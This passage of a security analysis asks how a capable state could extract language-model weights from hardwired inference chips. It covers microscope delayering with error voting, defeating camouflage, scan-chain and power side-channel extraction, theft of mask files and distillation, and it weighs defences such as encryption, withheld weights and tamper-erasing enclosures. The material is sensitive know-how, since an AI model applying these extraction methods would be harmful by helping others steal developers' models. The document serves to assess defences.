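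Some of the sensitive numbers are easy to locate. Developers who quantise a model usually leave a few small sets of numbers in a more precise format. In a language model, these include the normalisation weights, which keep intermediate results within a suitable range. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped bits only in these small sets. This reduced each of ten models, four of them language models, to chance performance in at least 81.5% of runs, typically with no more than 24 flips.

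Llama 3.1 8B has about 266,000 normalisation weights, or 0.003% of the total. An analyst who knew where they were could photograph them more slowly, use more samples, and have a person check the doubtful ones. At two seconds each, one person could check all of them in about four weeks.

### Mistakes in the order or the scale

A wrong scale factor does more damage than a wrong weight because it changes every weight in its block. For example, a block might store four weights as 5, −2, 1 and −7 with a scale factor of 0.06. Misreading −7 as −6 changes one weight from −0.42 to −0.36, but misreading the scale factor as 0.12 doubles all four.

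Errors with the same sign also add up faster. If 100 products are each wrong by one unit, with random signs, the errors mostly cancel and the sum is typically wrong by about 10, compared with 100 if all the errors have the same sign.

*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports how many weights one wrong bit can change in a table of 16.8 million weights from Llama 3 8B. A selected wrong bit changed one weight without quantisation and 70 with AWQ, a common quantisation method in which groups of weights share a scale factor. Two other, more compact formats use shared data to reconstruct many blocks of weights. In simulations, one wrong bit changed 44% of the table in one of these formats and practically all of it in the other.

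Many formats store scale factors as floating-point numbers, which have fraction bits for the digits and exponent bits for the size. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues at AMD (2026) tested the effect of errors in these bits, mostly in intermediate results rather than weights. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, flipping any one of the four lowest fraction bits in every number they targeted reduced quality by less than 1%, but flipping an exponent bit ruined the output. If a scale factor of 0.06 is stored in BF16, an error in its top exponent bit makes it more than 10³⁸ times too large, which an analyst would notice.

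The same weakness affects models that store their weights in BF16. In *RangeGuard* (2026), a few unlucky flips in exponent bits reduced a language model to nearly random answers in 10 out of 100 trials. Quantised weights are easier to copy in this respect because they have no exponent that can cause such large errors. The HC2's floating-point format will have exponent bits, but having only four bits in total limits the possible error.

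Putting the weights in the wrong order can be as destructive as misreading them. If the analyst shifts a row by one place, every weight in it multiplies the wrong input. If the 16 possible values are equally common, about 94% of the weights in that row would be wrong even though the analyst had read every cell correctly.

But a mistake of this kind usually has a simple cause, such as a wrong rule about which columns are mirrored. The damage is obvious, and correcting the rule repairs millions of weights at once. Scattered errors are less harmful but much more tedious to remove.

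### Reading three samples and taking a vote

An analyst can remove most scattered errors by reading the same cell on three chips and taking the value that at least two of them agree on. The result can be wrong only if at least two readings are wrong. If each reading has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. For the HC1's 8 billion weights, the number of errors falls from 80 million to at most 2.4 million.

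A majority vote should leave even fewer errors for a cell with 16 possible values, because two wrong readings may disagree with each other. If wrong readings were spread evenly over the other 15 values, about 160,000 weights would get a wrong majority. In another 2.2 million cases, all three readings would differ, so the software could mark those cells for another scan. If most mistakes are between neighbouring wires, two wrong readings would agree more often and more errors would survive the vote, but those errors would be small.

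With five samples, the chance that at least three readings are wrong is about 0.001%, which leaves at most about 80,000 errors. For a trillion weights, the analyst would need 150 chips to read three samples of each pattern, or 250 to read five, and a customer with thousands of chips could spare that many.

*Cambricon-LLM* (2024) describes a chip design that stores a language model in error-prone flash memory. To correct errors, it keeps two extra copies of the most important weights and takes a majority vote on each bit. It also has to protect the addresses that link each copy to its weight. Someone comparing photographs of three chips has a similar problem, because the vote is meaningless if the photographs are misaligned by one cell.

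Voting doesn't remove errors that all the samples share. Two vias might be so close together that the software always merges them, or the polishing might always go too deep near the edge of the chip. If such problems cause the same 0.1% of cells to be misread on every sample, 8 million weights stay wrong however many chips the analyst reads. That is over three times the number of independent errors left after a vote of three.

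To find shared errors, the analyst has to vary the method. The analyst could polish one sample by a different process and reread the pictures with a second program trained on different images. A practice run on the HC1 would show which cells are misread on every sample, and similar cells would probably be misread in a chip that holds a secret model and uses the same cell design.

The values of the weights can also help reveal reading errors. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* notes that the weights in various models follow a bell-shaped distribution, with most values near the middle. If a patch of the chip appears to contain far too many large weights, the analyst has probably misread it or mistaken something else for weights.

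### Checking the copy against a working chip

A customer who destroys some chips to read their weights can keep others running and compare their output with the copy's. The HC1's designers say it is fully digital, so it should always produce the same output for the same input if it picks the most probable token each time. An exact copy that rounded its intermediate results the same way would match it token for token.

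The analyst could give the original chip and the copy the beginnings of 10,000 sentences and compare the next token each produces. Suppose they agree on 9,700. The analyst then changes one assumption, such as the values that the three-bit codes stand for, and the number rises to 9,900. The new assumption is probably better. This method works well for checking rules that affect many weights, but not for checking single cells.

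Errors in a copy of the chip that Li proposes would be easier to find, because that chip sends intermediate results to the host computer. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and for each token the chip would send the host two lists of 4,096 numbers from every layer. If the copy's lists matched the chip's up to layer 11 but not in layer 12, the analyst would know to look in layer 12. The HC1 does this part of the calculation itself, so its owner can't see these results in normal use.

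The analyst could also repair the copy by training it to predict text generated by an HC1. At Taalas's claimed speed of 17,000 tokens a second, one chip can generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day. The training would adjust only the weights on which the samples disagreed and keep the rest fixed. That means adjusting a few million weights instead of 8 billion, which should be much easier than training a new model to imitate the chip. The repaired weights might differ from the originals, but this wouldn't matter if the copy worked equally well. No one has published such a repair, so it is uncertain how well it would work.

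### When the architecture is secret

If the model's architecture is secret, the analyst also has to work out how the tables of weights fit together. Some of this is visible in the layout. The size of an array shows how many inputs and outputs a table has, and the number of similar arrays suggests how many layers the model has.

The rest is in the circuits between the arrays, which apply the simple functions to the sums, compute attention, and carry the results to the next layer. To get a netlist of these circuits, the analyst must photograph every level down to the transistors, but the area is much smaller. If one copy of each circuit fits into 5 square millimetres, one beam using 4 nm pixels at 440 nanoseconds each could scan a level in about a day and a half, and 15 levels in less than a month.

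The analyst has to recover these circuits correctly, because a mistake in one would affect every result that passes through that circuit. A person can check a small circuit by working out what it does, but can't check a billion separate weights that way. Karadağ and colleagues suggest that some errors are easier to correct in the netlist than in the photographs, for instance by checking that the netlist's structure is consistent. If 31 copies of a circuit are identical and the 32nd is missing a wire, the analyst has probably made a mistake.

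A chip that leaves part of the calculation to a host computer reveals more of the model's architecture. In Li's design, the host is the customer's computer, which has to run the software for tokens and attention. The traffic between the host and the chip would also show the number of layers, the length of the lists passed between layers, and the size of the vocabulary.

Abumandour and colleagues list several other ways researchers have recovered a model's architecture, including studying its compiled software and, for language models, sending it queries. That work used ordinary computers, but a hardwired chip takes queries and returns answers in the same way.

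The analyst can test any details that remain unclear by trying the plausible options. Four possible functions for one step and three possible arrangements for another give 12 versions of the model. With nearly all the weights in place, most of the wrong versions should produce gibberish, and the analyst can compare the rest with the working chip.

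## Can designers make the weights unreadable?

Designers can make the weights in a hardwired chip harder to read, but most published methods would probably only delay a capable state. A more promising approach is to make the model also depend on something not stored in the metal, such as a key in erasable memory, so that reading the metal is not enough. The most secure versions give up much of what makes hardwiring attractive.

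### Transistors that look the same

A transistor switches on when its input voltage passes a level called the threshold voltage. The factory sets this level partly by doping, or adding small amounts of other elements to the silicon. Two transistors can therefore have the same shape and wiring but behave differently. Designers can use such differences to hide what a circuit does, a technique called camouflage.

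In *Digital IP Protection Using Threshold Voltage Control*, Davis, Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) propose a gate that outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are on. Some inputs are decoys, connected to transistors with a high threshold voltage that carry less than a third of the normal current, too little to change the result. An analyst who photographs the gate sees all the inputs but can't tell which are decoys.

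The team simulated two circuits for a 65 nm process. Their multiplier was 27% smaller than a conventional one and used 30% less power, but these savings came from the unusual type of gate, not from the camouflage. Only 112 of its 4,382 cells had decoys. Other designs have far higher overheads. *Covert Gates* (Shakya, Shen and colleagues, 2019) cites a threshold-voltage gate with 7.3 times the area, 9.2 times the power and 6.6 times the delay of an ordinary gate.

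A ROM can hide its data in the same way in less area, since each cell needs only one transistor with either a high or a low threshold. But fitting a four-bit weight into one transistor would be hard. In the 65 nm process, the low and high thresholds average 280 and 604 millivolts, and individual transistors typically deviate from these averages by about 20 millivolts. Sixteen evenly spaced levels in that range would be only about 22 millivolts apart, so the chip couldn't read them reliably. The designer would need several transistors per weight. The factory would also have to set the weights when it dopes the silicon, before it adds any wiring, so it couldn't make most of the chip in advance and add the model at the end.

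### Making the doping visible

Kömmerling and Kuhn used a chemical stain to reveal bits stored in threshold voltages in a smartcard ROM (*Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, 1999). Their result cast doubt on the later claim by Davis and colleagues that reverse engineering can never reveal what their circuits do.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, then showed that a scanning electron microscope can reveal doping without a stain. They made a 180 nm test chip whose cells stored their bits only in the type of doping. The cells looked the same under an optical microscope, but in the electron microscope images, each of the four combinations of doping and surrounding silicon had a different brightness.

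The differences come from electric charge. At certain settings, the microscope's beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, so the surface becomes positively charged. The charged surface then pulls some of the escaping electrons back, so fewer reach the detector and the spot looks dark. A contact connected to a large conducting region can draw replacement electrons from it, so the contact stays brighter. The doping determines the size of that region.

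Sugawara and colleagues needed up to four times the magnification to distinguish all four combinations, and therefore up to 16 times as many images as for a metal layer. If the estimate of 42 days for one layer of the HC1 also grew 16-fold, the scan would take about 670 days with one microscope, or five weeks with 20. The result comes from a much older process, so the factor could be different at 6 nm. Still, it seems that a state could afford the extra work this kind of camouflage creates.

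Some designers of camouflaged gates acknowledge that attackers could identify the gates by measuring their doping. *Threshold-Dependent Camouflaged Cells to Secure Circuits Against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2016) says that better measurements of doping could defeat its gates and calls this a "natural cat-and-mouse game". *Gate Camouflaging Using Reconfigurable ISFET-Based Threshold Voltage Defined Logic* (2023) notes that several methods can already measure doping and reveal what a gate does.

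### Connections that aren't real

Shakya and colleagues tried to make camouflage that an electron microscope can't detect. Their "covert gates" look like ordinary gates but have inputs that do nothing. Behind each dummy input, one transistor is always on, because of a doped layer only about 5 nm deep, and another is always off, because a thin insulating film cuts its connections. Making the gates requires three extra masks. The team made test structures with channels as short as 90 nm and found no visible difference from normal ones at any microscope setting they tried.

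Farheen, Botero and colleagues (2021), from the same group, studied the insulating films more closely in *Proof of Reverse Engineering Barrier*. They made real contacts and dummy contacts containing a 17 nm film, then imaged both at a wide range of beam energies and dwell times. Neither people nor machine-learning software could usefully tell the two kinds apart. However, these were laboratory prototypes with gold contacts, and the researchers were testing their own defence. An independent team with finished chips might be better at telling the contacts apart.

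False vias could suit a weight array better than doping does. If each cell on the HC1 connects to one of 16 wires, the designer could place a via at all 16 and put an insulating film in 15 of them. A photograph would show 16 identical vias in every cell. For 8 billion weights, the factory would have to make 120 billion films, and any film that leaked could connect a cell to the wrong wire. Davis and colleagues say false vias also need a special manufacturing process and increase the capacitance between wires, which makes a chip slower and less efficient.

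An analyst could still look for the films. At the depth of the film, a dummy via contains insulator where a real one contains metal. Polishing a large area to within 17 nm of the right depth would be very difficult, but the analyst could use many samples and expose a small patch of each, after cutting a few cells open from the side to find the depth. This camouflage would probably add more work for the analyst than any other kind considered here, but no one has shown that a factory could make it at this scale.

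Shakya and colleagues also describe a proposal to make wires from magnesium, which oxidises when the analyst exposes it to air. Real wires then look the same as dummy wires that the factory oxidised on purpose. They note that the proposal included no microscope images and that magnesium wiring might not be reliable. An analyst might also prevent the oxidation by keeping the sample in a vacuum.

Camouflage is also weak against an analyst who can test a working chip. Suppose a gate could be a NAND, a NOR or an XOR. If both inputs are 0, the first two output 1 and the XOR outputs 0, so this one test is enough if the gate is an XOR. For a large circuit, the analyst can use software called a SAT solver, which treats every unknown gate as part of a key and searches for the key that reproduces the chip's outputs. Both attacks usually rely on the scan chain, a test circuit that lets the factory set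 and read values inside the chip, so a supplier would have to disable it permanently.

*Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging* (Fan, Koblah and Forte, 2026) describes a way to disguise a whole circuit as a different one, for example by making part of one cipher look like part of another. Fan et al. consider covert gates the state of the art, but say that solvers and AI-based tools can eventually undo camouflage that hides only individual gates. In simulations with a 90 nm design library, disguising the whole circuit took 2–14% more area. This method might help hide a secret model's architecture, but it would be less useful for hiding weights, because the analyst already knows they are in the large regular arrays.

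### Encrypting the weights

Smartcard makers faced a similar problem and started encrypting their memories. SRLabs' *Reviving Smart Card Analysis* explains that newer cards hide the decryption circuit inside the processor. If the key is also part of the fixed circuit, hiding the decryption circuit only delays an analyst, as Lanieri's colleagues showed when they set out to recover his chip's decryption circuit. The key therefore has to be in memory that the chip can erase.

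A smartcard processor reads its ROM a few bytes at a time, so one decryption circuit is enough. The HC1 uses nearly all its weights for every token. At its claimed speed and four bits per weight, a similar chip with encrypted weights would have to decrypt about 68 terabytes a second, nearly ten times the memory traffic of Microsoft's Maia 200.

The decryption circuits might fit on the chip. Sugawara and colleagues put a compact circuit for AES, the standard cipher, at about 15,000 gates. It does one of the cipher's ten rounds in each clock cycle. At an assumed billion cycles a second, one such circuit can decrypt 1.6 gigabytes a second, so the chip would need about 42,500 of them. At four transistors per gate, that makes 2.5 billion transistors, or about 5% of the HC1's total. (This is a rough calculation that ignores wiring and power.)

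A bigger problem for encryption is that the most efficient hardwired designs, probably including the HC1, never read out a weight. Each connection leads straight to the right product or multiplier, and if the designers encrypted the pattern of connections, each would lead to the wrong one. To use encrypted weights, the chip would have to read each one, decrypt it and send the result to an ordinary multiplier.

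That is much closer to how other AI chips work. Liu and colleagues say that reading a weight from SRAM typically takes several times as much energy as calculating with it, and avoiding that step is a large part of their design's advantage. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) makes a similar objection to decrypting weights at run time on chips that calculate inside their memory. An encrypted ROM would still be denser than SRAM and wouldn't need external memory, so hardwiring would keep some of its benefits.

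The key is also a weak point, because every chip made from the same masks contains the same encrypted pattern and needs the same key. An analyst who gets the key from one chip can decrypt them all. Some chips derive a key from tiny random differences between their transistors, using a circuit called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. This key is different on every chip, so it can't decrypt the shared pattern directly, but the supplier could use it to encrypt a copy of the common key for each chip. The chip then wouldn't store the common key in readable form, but it would still have to reconstruct it whenever it ran.

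### Scrambling the inputs instead

Hiding the order of the weights adds much less overhead than encrypting each one. For example, a neuron with the weights 2, −1, 2 and 0 and the inputs 5, 3, 1 and 4 should output 9. The designer could store the weights in the order −1, 0, 2, 2 and use a secret key to rearrange the inputs to match. Without the key, the inputs are multiplied by the wrong weights and the output is −5 + 0 + 2 + 8 = 5.

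For a 4,096-by-4,096 table, the chip would only have to rearrange 4,096 inputs rather than decrypt 16.8 million weights. The weights can also stay in efficient hardwired cells, because the chip never needs to read them out.

Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, designed a circuit of this kind for memristors, components that store a weight as an electrical resistance. It increases the number of transistors by 2.34%. In a simulated array of 256 by 128, this circuit and a watermark together added 5.5% to the delay and 9.8% to the power. That was their largest array, and a table of 16.8 million weights is 512 times as big. They used made-up weights instead of trained ones and didn't test any attacks.

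They say the key has about 2¹⁰⁹ possible values, far too many to try. But the number of keys is a poor measure of security if the analyst can find the key piece by piece. A substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another, has about 2⁸⁸ possible keys, yet people solve such ciphers by hand because some letters are more common than others.

The circuit swaps inputs within groups of three, which may make it especially weak. An array with 128 rows has 42 such groups, each with six possible orders, so there are 6⁴² possible arrangements, or about 2¹⁰⁹, the number that Rahman and Burleson give. An analyst could see from the wiring which inputs belong to which group. If Rahman and Burleson calculated their number this way, an analyst who could test one group at a time would have to try at most 42 × 6 = 252 possibilities.

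Testing one group at a time is easy if the analyst can observe the array's outputs, but harder with only the chip's final text. Even then, a partly correct order should make the copy predict text slightly better than a completely wrong one, which would guide the search in a way that a partly correct key to a good cipher would not. The analyst may also be able to use the weights themselves, because a row with unusually large weights in one table may correspond to an unusual column in the table before it. It's uncertain how well these methods would work on a full-sized language model with a separate, unrestricted permutation for each table.

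Rajendran and colleagues combine swapping with changes of sign. If the chip stores a weight with the wrong sign and reverses the sign of its input, the two changes cancel, because (−*w*) × (−*x*) = *wx*. They take the key from a PUF and apply the method to a small network that recognises handwritten digits using only weights of 1 and −1. The network is right 96.74% of the time with the key and between 8% and 13% of the time without it, which is about as good as guessing among ten digits. The extra circuits use less than 1% of the chip's power.

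This shows that the stored weights are useless as they are, but not that they are hard to unscramble. Rajendran and colleagues assume that the attacker can read all the weights but never gets access to the PUF, and they only test an attacker who uses the scrambled weights unchanged. Their design also uses rewritable memory, so each chip can have its own scrambling, which a hardwired chip can't have because its pattern comes from masks shared with other chips.

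Either scheme is safer than a scramble that is fixed in the metal. Kömmerling and Kuhn found smartcards that scrambled the wires from the memory, but they could easily see from the vias which wire went where.

### Leaving part of the model out

A supplier could also leave some of the weights out of the metal and load them into SRAM when the chip starts. Then even a perfect reading of the fixed pattern would give the analyst an incomplete model. The supplier has to decide how much to withhold, because a part essential to the model may still be easy to replace.

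For example, designers could store the roughly 266,000 normalisation weights in Llama 3.1 8B in SRAM instead of hardwiring them. This would take very little SRAM, and the model would probably produce gibberish without them. But an analyst could guess starting values for the missing weights and train only those until the copy predicted the chip's text. At its claimed speed, one HC1 generates over 5,000 tokens a day for each missing weight. Withholding these weights would probably protect the model for days or weeks.

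Withholding a random 1% of all weights would also be a weak defence. The analyst would know which weights were missing and could replace each with an average value. If the 16 possible values were evenly spaced and equally common, this would add about 2.5 times the error already caused by rounding. The copy would be worse than the original but a good starting point for further training. At 10%, the added error would be about 25 times the rounding error, and the copy would probably be useless until someone retrained it.

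The number of transistors needed also rises with the share of weights that the supplier withholds. An SRAM cell uses six transistors per bit, so a four-bit weight takes 24. For a model with 8 billion weights, the cells alone would need 192 billion transistors if the supplier withheld every weight.

| Share withheld | Weights in SRAM | Transistors needed | Compared with the HC1's 53 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
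| 1% | 80 million | 1.9 billion | 4% |
| 10% | 800 million | 19 billion | 36% |
| 50% | 4 billion | 96 billion | 181% |

Protecting about 10% of the weights may therefore be practical, though it would make the chip noticeably larger. It is less clear whether that would be enough, because the other 90% contain most of what the model learned, and the customer has thousands of chips that show how the complete model behaves. Retraining the missing 800 million weights would take a lot of computing power, but it should still take far less than training the whole model. A supplier could test this by removing different shares of an open model's weights and measuring how much training it takes to restore the model's performance.

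The withheld weights also have to get to the chip. If the supplier sends them over a network each time the chip starts, the customer depends on the supplier, a dependence that hardwired chips were supposed to avoid. If a sealed module in the customer's building supplies them, the customer's analysts can attack the module. While the chip is running, analysts can also try to read these weights from its SRAM.

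### Enclosures that erase their contents

Banks have long used sealed modules to protect the keys for their customers' PINs. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that these modules keep their keys in SRAM with a constant power supply, and that sensors cut the power when someone opens the case. The IBM 4758, a leading module of the early 2000s, is wrapped in a plastic sheet with four overlapping zigzag patterns of conducting material. Cutting through the sheet is likely to break a conductor, which causes the module to erase its keys.

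These enclosures can work very well. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the 4758 and never found a way through its hardware, although they found flaws in the banking software that ran on it. Its certification was meant to cover attacks by well-funded organisations. This is encouraging for a supplier, but the students had far fewer resources than a capable state.

Other protected devices have failed. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to expose a live, battery-powered chip inside a device protected by sensing wires set in epoxy. An attacker may also be able to chill a module, cut it open and reconnect the memory before the data fades, because SRAM can keep its contents without power for several seconds below −20°C and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. In one module that had held the same keys for years, about 90% of the relevant bits returned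 to their old values when the power came back on. Better modules have temperature alarms, but *Tamper Resistance* warns that aircraft holds can be as cold as −40°C, so a sensitive module may destroy its keys during delivery.

The sensors also need power. Kömmerling and Kuhn point out that an ordinary smartcard has no battery, so an attacker can disable the erasing circuit before switching the card on. They also found cards with badly designed protective meshes, and used an ion beam to drill between the lines of one. A protected AI chip would need a battery that lasts for years and an enclosure that can get rid of 200 watts of heat without leaving gaps in the mesh.

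When a tamper alarm cuts the power, it erases the SRAM but leaves the vias that encode the hardwired weights intact. The analyst loses only the key or the withheld part of the weights that was stored in SRAM.

An enclosure could destroy the metal too, but only by destroying the chip. *Tamper Resistance* says that some military devices contain a small charge of thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to destroy the memory chips. A supplier could in theory do the same with AI chips. But a customer might not want thousands of incendiary devices in a data centre, where a false alarm would destroy a chip and possibly start a fire. The charge would also have to destroy the whole chip, since a surviving fragment would contain millions of readable weights.

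A state also has the advantage of having many chips to try. If each attempt to open an enclosure had a 1% chance of success, and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success and 500 would give over 99%. The chances would improve as the analysts learned from their failures. If every chip uses the same key, they only need to succeed once. Apart from chip design, a supplier could use custody measures, such as counting or inspecting the delivered chips, to notice missing ones.

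### Which defences could stop a capable state?

Camouflage and scrambled inputs make extraction more expensive, but a capable state could probably afford it. Strong encryption could keep the weights from such a state, as long as no one extracts the key from even one chip. Withholding a large part of the model might also work if that part proves too expensive to retrain. Both of these defenses depend on an enclosure that a state's best laboratories can't open, even in hundreds of attempts.

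A supplier that trusts such an enclosure may not need hardwired weights, because it could put an ordinary AI chip inside and load the model in encrypted form. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the ordinary chip would lose the entire model, while a hardwired chip would lose only the key or the withheld part, and the analyst could work on the rest indefinitely.

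## Could the weights be obtained without taking the chip apart?

A capable state could get the weights without dissecting a chip if it managed to copy the design files, or perhaps if the supplier left the chip's test circuitry working. Measuring a running chip's power use or electromagnetic signals is a much less promising way to recover billions of weights, though it might reveal a cryptographic key. Without the weights, the state could still train its own model to imitate the chip's answers.

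### Test circuitry

The scan chain, which can help an analyst undo camouflage, could also reveal the weights. A tester runs the chip for a set number of clock cycles, stops it, and shifts out the contents of its registers one bit at a time. If those registers hold each layer's results, the tester can calculate the weights.

Potluri and Aysu (2021), in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, showed in simulation that a model's weights can be extracted through a chip's scan chain. Their attacker is a company that tests chips for the manufacturer, so it has access to the scan chain. It already knows the model's architecture and has reverse engineered the chip to find each register's position in the chain, so this route may still involve taking a sample or two apart.

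In one of their examples, a neuron multiplies an input by 0.0385, subtracts 0.0236, and outputs the result if it is positive. With the other inputs at zero, an input of 1.4 gives 0.0303 and an input of 2.4 gives 0.0688. The input rises by 1 and the output by 0.0385, so the weight is 0.0385.

Later layers are harder to recover because changing one input usually changes many of the numbers that reach them. Potluri and Aysu used software to find inputs that switch on only one neuron in the previous layer, so they could again solve for one weight at a time. They recovered six small networks with no error above about 10⁻¹³. The smallest had 210 parameters. The largest, which recognises handwritten digits, had 100,480 and took about 43,000 queries to recover. They did not test quantised networks.

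The HC1 has about 80,000 times as many weights as the largest of these networks, and no one seems to have published such an attack on a language model. But the size might not be a serious obstacle. If an analyst can read what goes into and comes out of a 4,096-by-4,096 table, 4,096 sufficiently different inputs provide enough equations to solve for all 16.8 million weights. Rounding in the chip would make the results inexact, but the analyst could correct many of them by choosing the nearest of the 16 possible values.

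A customer might not even need a scan chain to extract weights from the chip that Li proposes. The host computer sends the first layer a list of 4,096 numbers, and the chip returns two lists, each the product of the input and a table of weights. As Li describes the calculation, if the customer's software sends a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, each returned list is one row of a table. Repeating this for all 4,096 positions would give the customer both tables, or about 34 million weights. Li doesn't discuss this possibility. The other tables would take more work because their results pass through further steps before the host sees them. The HC1 keeps its intermediate results on the chip, which is safer.

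A supplier can disable the scan chain before delivery, but may want to leave it enabled for testing chips already in use. Potluri and Koushanfar (2024), in *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, report that most semiconductor companies are looking into such tests to catch silent errors. They found no published defences against scan attacks on neural-network chips, though some defences for cipher chips might also work on them. They also point out that an attacker would find it extremely difficult to stop a complicated AI chip at exactly the right clock cycle.

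### Power use and electromagnetic signals

Transistors draw current when they switch, so a chip's power use and electromagnetic field depend slightly on the numbers it is processing. An analyst who knows an input can guess a weight, predict its effect on the power use or field, and check the prediction against measurements.

For example, if the input is 3, a weight of 5 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary, while a weight of 4 gives 12, or 1100. If the chip uses more power when a result contains more 1s, it would draw more power with a weight of 5 than with a weight of 4. The difference is tiny compared with the noise from the rest of the chip, so the analyst needs many thousands of recordings with different inputs.

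Li acknowledges that fixed weights produce repeatable power signatures, and that an attacker could recover the weights by recording these signatures over millions of cycles. A GPU that runs the same model all day has the same problem, because it also reuses the same weights. Li estimates that the main equipment for the attack would cost about $70,000, and that protection would add 10–20% to the chip's area and power use. But these attacks traditionally target cryptographic keys of 128 to 256 bits, and Li expects that recovering billions of weights would require new techniques.

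Researchers have recovered weights from real GPUs, but only from small networks that process images. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues did this in *BarraCUDA* (2023) on Nvidia's Jetson devices, which are small computers with a built-in GPU. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attack took about 15 million recordings over ten days, and the attacker had to know the network's architecture and choose its inputs.

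In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) needed far fewer recordings on a newer Jetson. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, and report averages of 100,000 to 300,000 recordings. They needed fewer because they modelled the power use of a whole group of parallel calculations instead of just one. They also made the task easier by setting three of every four inputs to zero, so each result depended on only one weight.

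If every weight on the HC1 needed 100,000 recordings of its own, and the chip provided one recording per token at its claimed speed, the measurements would take about 1,500 years. This estimate is rough, and the time could be shorter because one recording contains information about many weights and a state could use many chips. But the HC1 probably does far more calculations at once than the Jetson, and each adds noise. Its owner also can't set most of a layer's inputs to zero, because the chip calculates those inputs from the text it is given.

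Potluri and Koushanfar consider physical measurements generally ineffective on highly parallel AI chips. They reviewed more than 130 papers on attacking and defending neural-network hardware, of which 81% dealt with a model's architecture and 19% with its weights. None dealt with transformers, the type of network used in language models.

That has since changed, but no one seems to have published the recovery of a whole language model this way. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues used an antenna some distance from a GPU to detect a signal related to a single weight in Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) measured the same model on a Raspberry Pi 5. They could identify with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 words it was producing, and could partly reconstruct the user's prompts. Recovering prompts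 and answers matters for privacy, but the owner of a hardwired chip already knows them.

The architecture is easier to recover than the weights. In *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) simulated a chip that computes inside 23 blocks of memory. The comparison is useful because the weights stay in fixed places, as they do on a hardwired chip. The model was LeNet, a small image network whose layer sizes imply about 62,000 weights.

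The team assumed that an attacker could measure each block's power use separately. Blocks that started at the same time belonged to the same layer, and the number of steps a block took to convert its results showed how many of its columns were in use. In one layer, three side-by-side blocks each used all 128 columns and a fourth used 96. The chip used four columns per output, so the layer had (3 × 128 + 96) / 4 = 120 outputs. By similar reasoning, the team recovered the whole architecture but none of the weights. The method began to fail with more noise or slower measurements.

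An analyst who is already delayering a chip may not need this, because much of the architecture is visible in the layout. Electrical measurements would be more useful for secrets that aren't in the metal. Horvath and colleagues suggest recovering only a model's adapter. The adapter is much smaller than the model, and the HC1 stores it in SRAM.

A key contains even less data to recover. Researchers have long used power and electromagnetic measurements to recover keys from cipher chips. If a hardwired chip decrypts its weights or unscrambles its inputs, it has to use its key whenever it runs, and the customer, who supplies the electricity, could measure its power draw. A sealed enclosure would therefore have to mask power and electromagnetic signals as well as detect drilling.

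### Copying the design files

Several companies have the weights in some form before the supplier delivers any chips. Li notes that the weights are already known when the design software produces the circuit. The chip's designers turn the weights into a pattern of wires, vias or logic, a mask maker puts that pattern on masks, and a foundry (TSMC for the HC1) uses the masks to make the chips.

The designers probably have the weights as an ordinary file. Someone who copied only the mask data would still have to work out the encoding, the order and the scale factors. But the data would show exactly where every via should be, so they wouldn't have to remove layers or deal with dust and misread cells. The foundry also has the patterns for the common layers, which show how the cells connect to the rest of the circuit.

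The mask data for an HC1 takes up more space than the chip's 3 to 6 gigabytes of weights because it describes shapes, but it should still fit on ordinary disks. Copying it could take hours, compared with weeks or months of microscope time. If a model were spread over 50 chips, a thief could copy all 50 patterns without obtaining any of the chips.

No one seems to have published a study of how well mask makers and foundries would protect a model. These companies have long experience with customers' secret designs and would lose business if they leaked them. But a leading AI model may be worth much more than a typical chip design, and a capable state can try to recruit an employee or break into a company's network. It may also be able to demand the files from a foundry in its territory.

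Camouflage is a defence against delayering, but it can't hide the weights from the foundry, which has to know which vias are real in order to make them. Encryption or scrambling can hide them if the supplier adds the key after manufacture. Any weights that the supplier keeps out of the metal are also absent from the masks.

### Imitating the chip's answers

A state could distill the model without recovering the weights, by asking the chip a huge number of questions and training another model to give similar answers. The new model can have a different architecture, and it may be nearly as useful on the topics covered in its training.

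A model distilled from the chip's answers may be much worse on subjects those answers don't cover. If the chip's model knows about a rare disease but no one asks about it, the new model won't learn about it from the answers. A copy of the weights includes everything the original learned. Potluri and Koushanfar warn that imitations can acquire a biased version of the original's abilities because the attacker usually lacks the original training data. They still consider distillation easier than exact recovery. Methods that calculate exact weights from answers alone usually work only on networks with two or three layers, while Llama 2 7B has 32.

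Imitation is easier when the chip is in the customer's own building. A supplier that sells access through its servers can limit the number of queries, charge for each one, and look for suspicious patterns. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine*, point out that queries to a local chip are hard to count, and that anyone who has the chip can collect its answers, whereas few people can probe its circuits.

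The chips' speed would also help. At Taalas's claimed speed, 1,000 HC1s would produce about 1.5 trillion tokens a day. Within days, the state would have trillions of tokens, the scale developers use to train language models from scratch. It could then discard most of the text and keep only the best answers.

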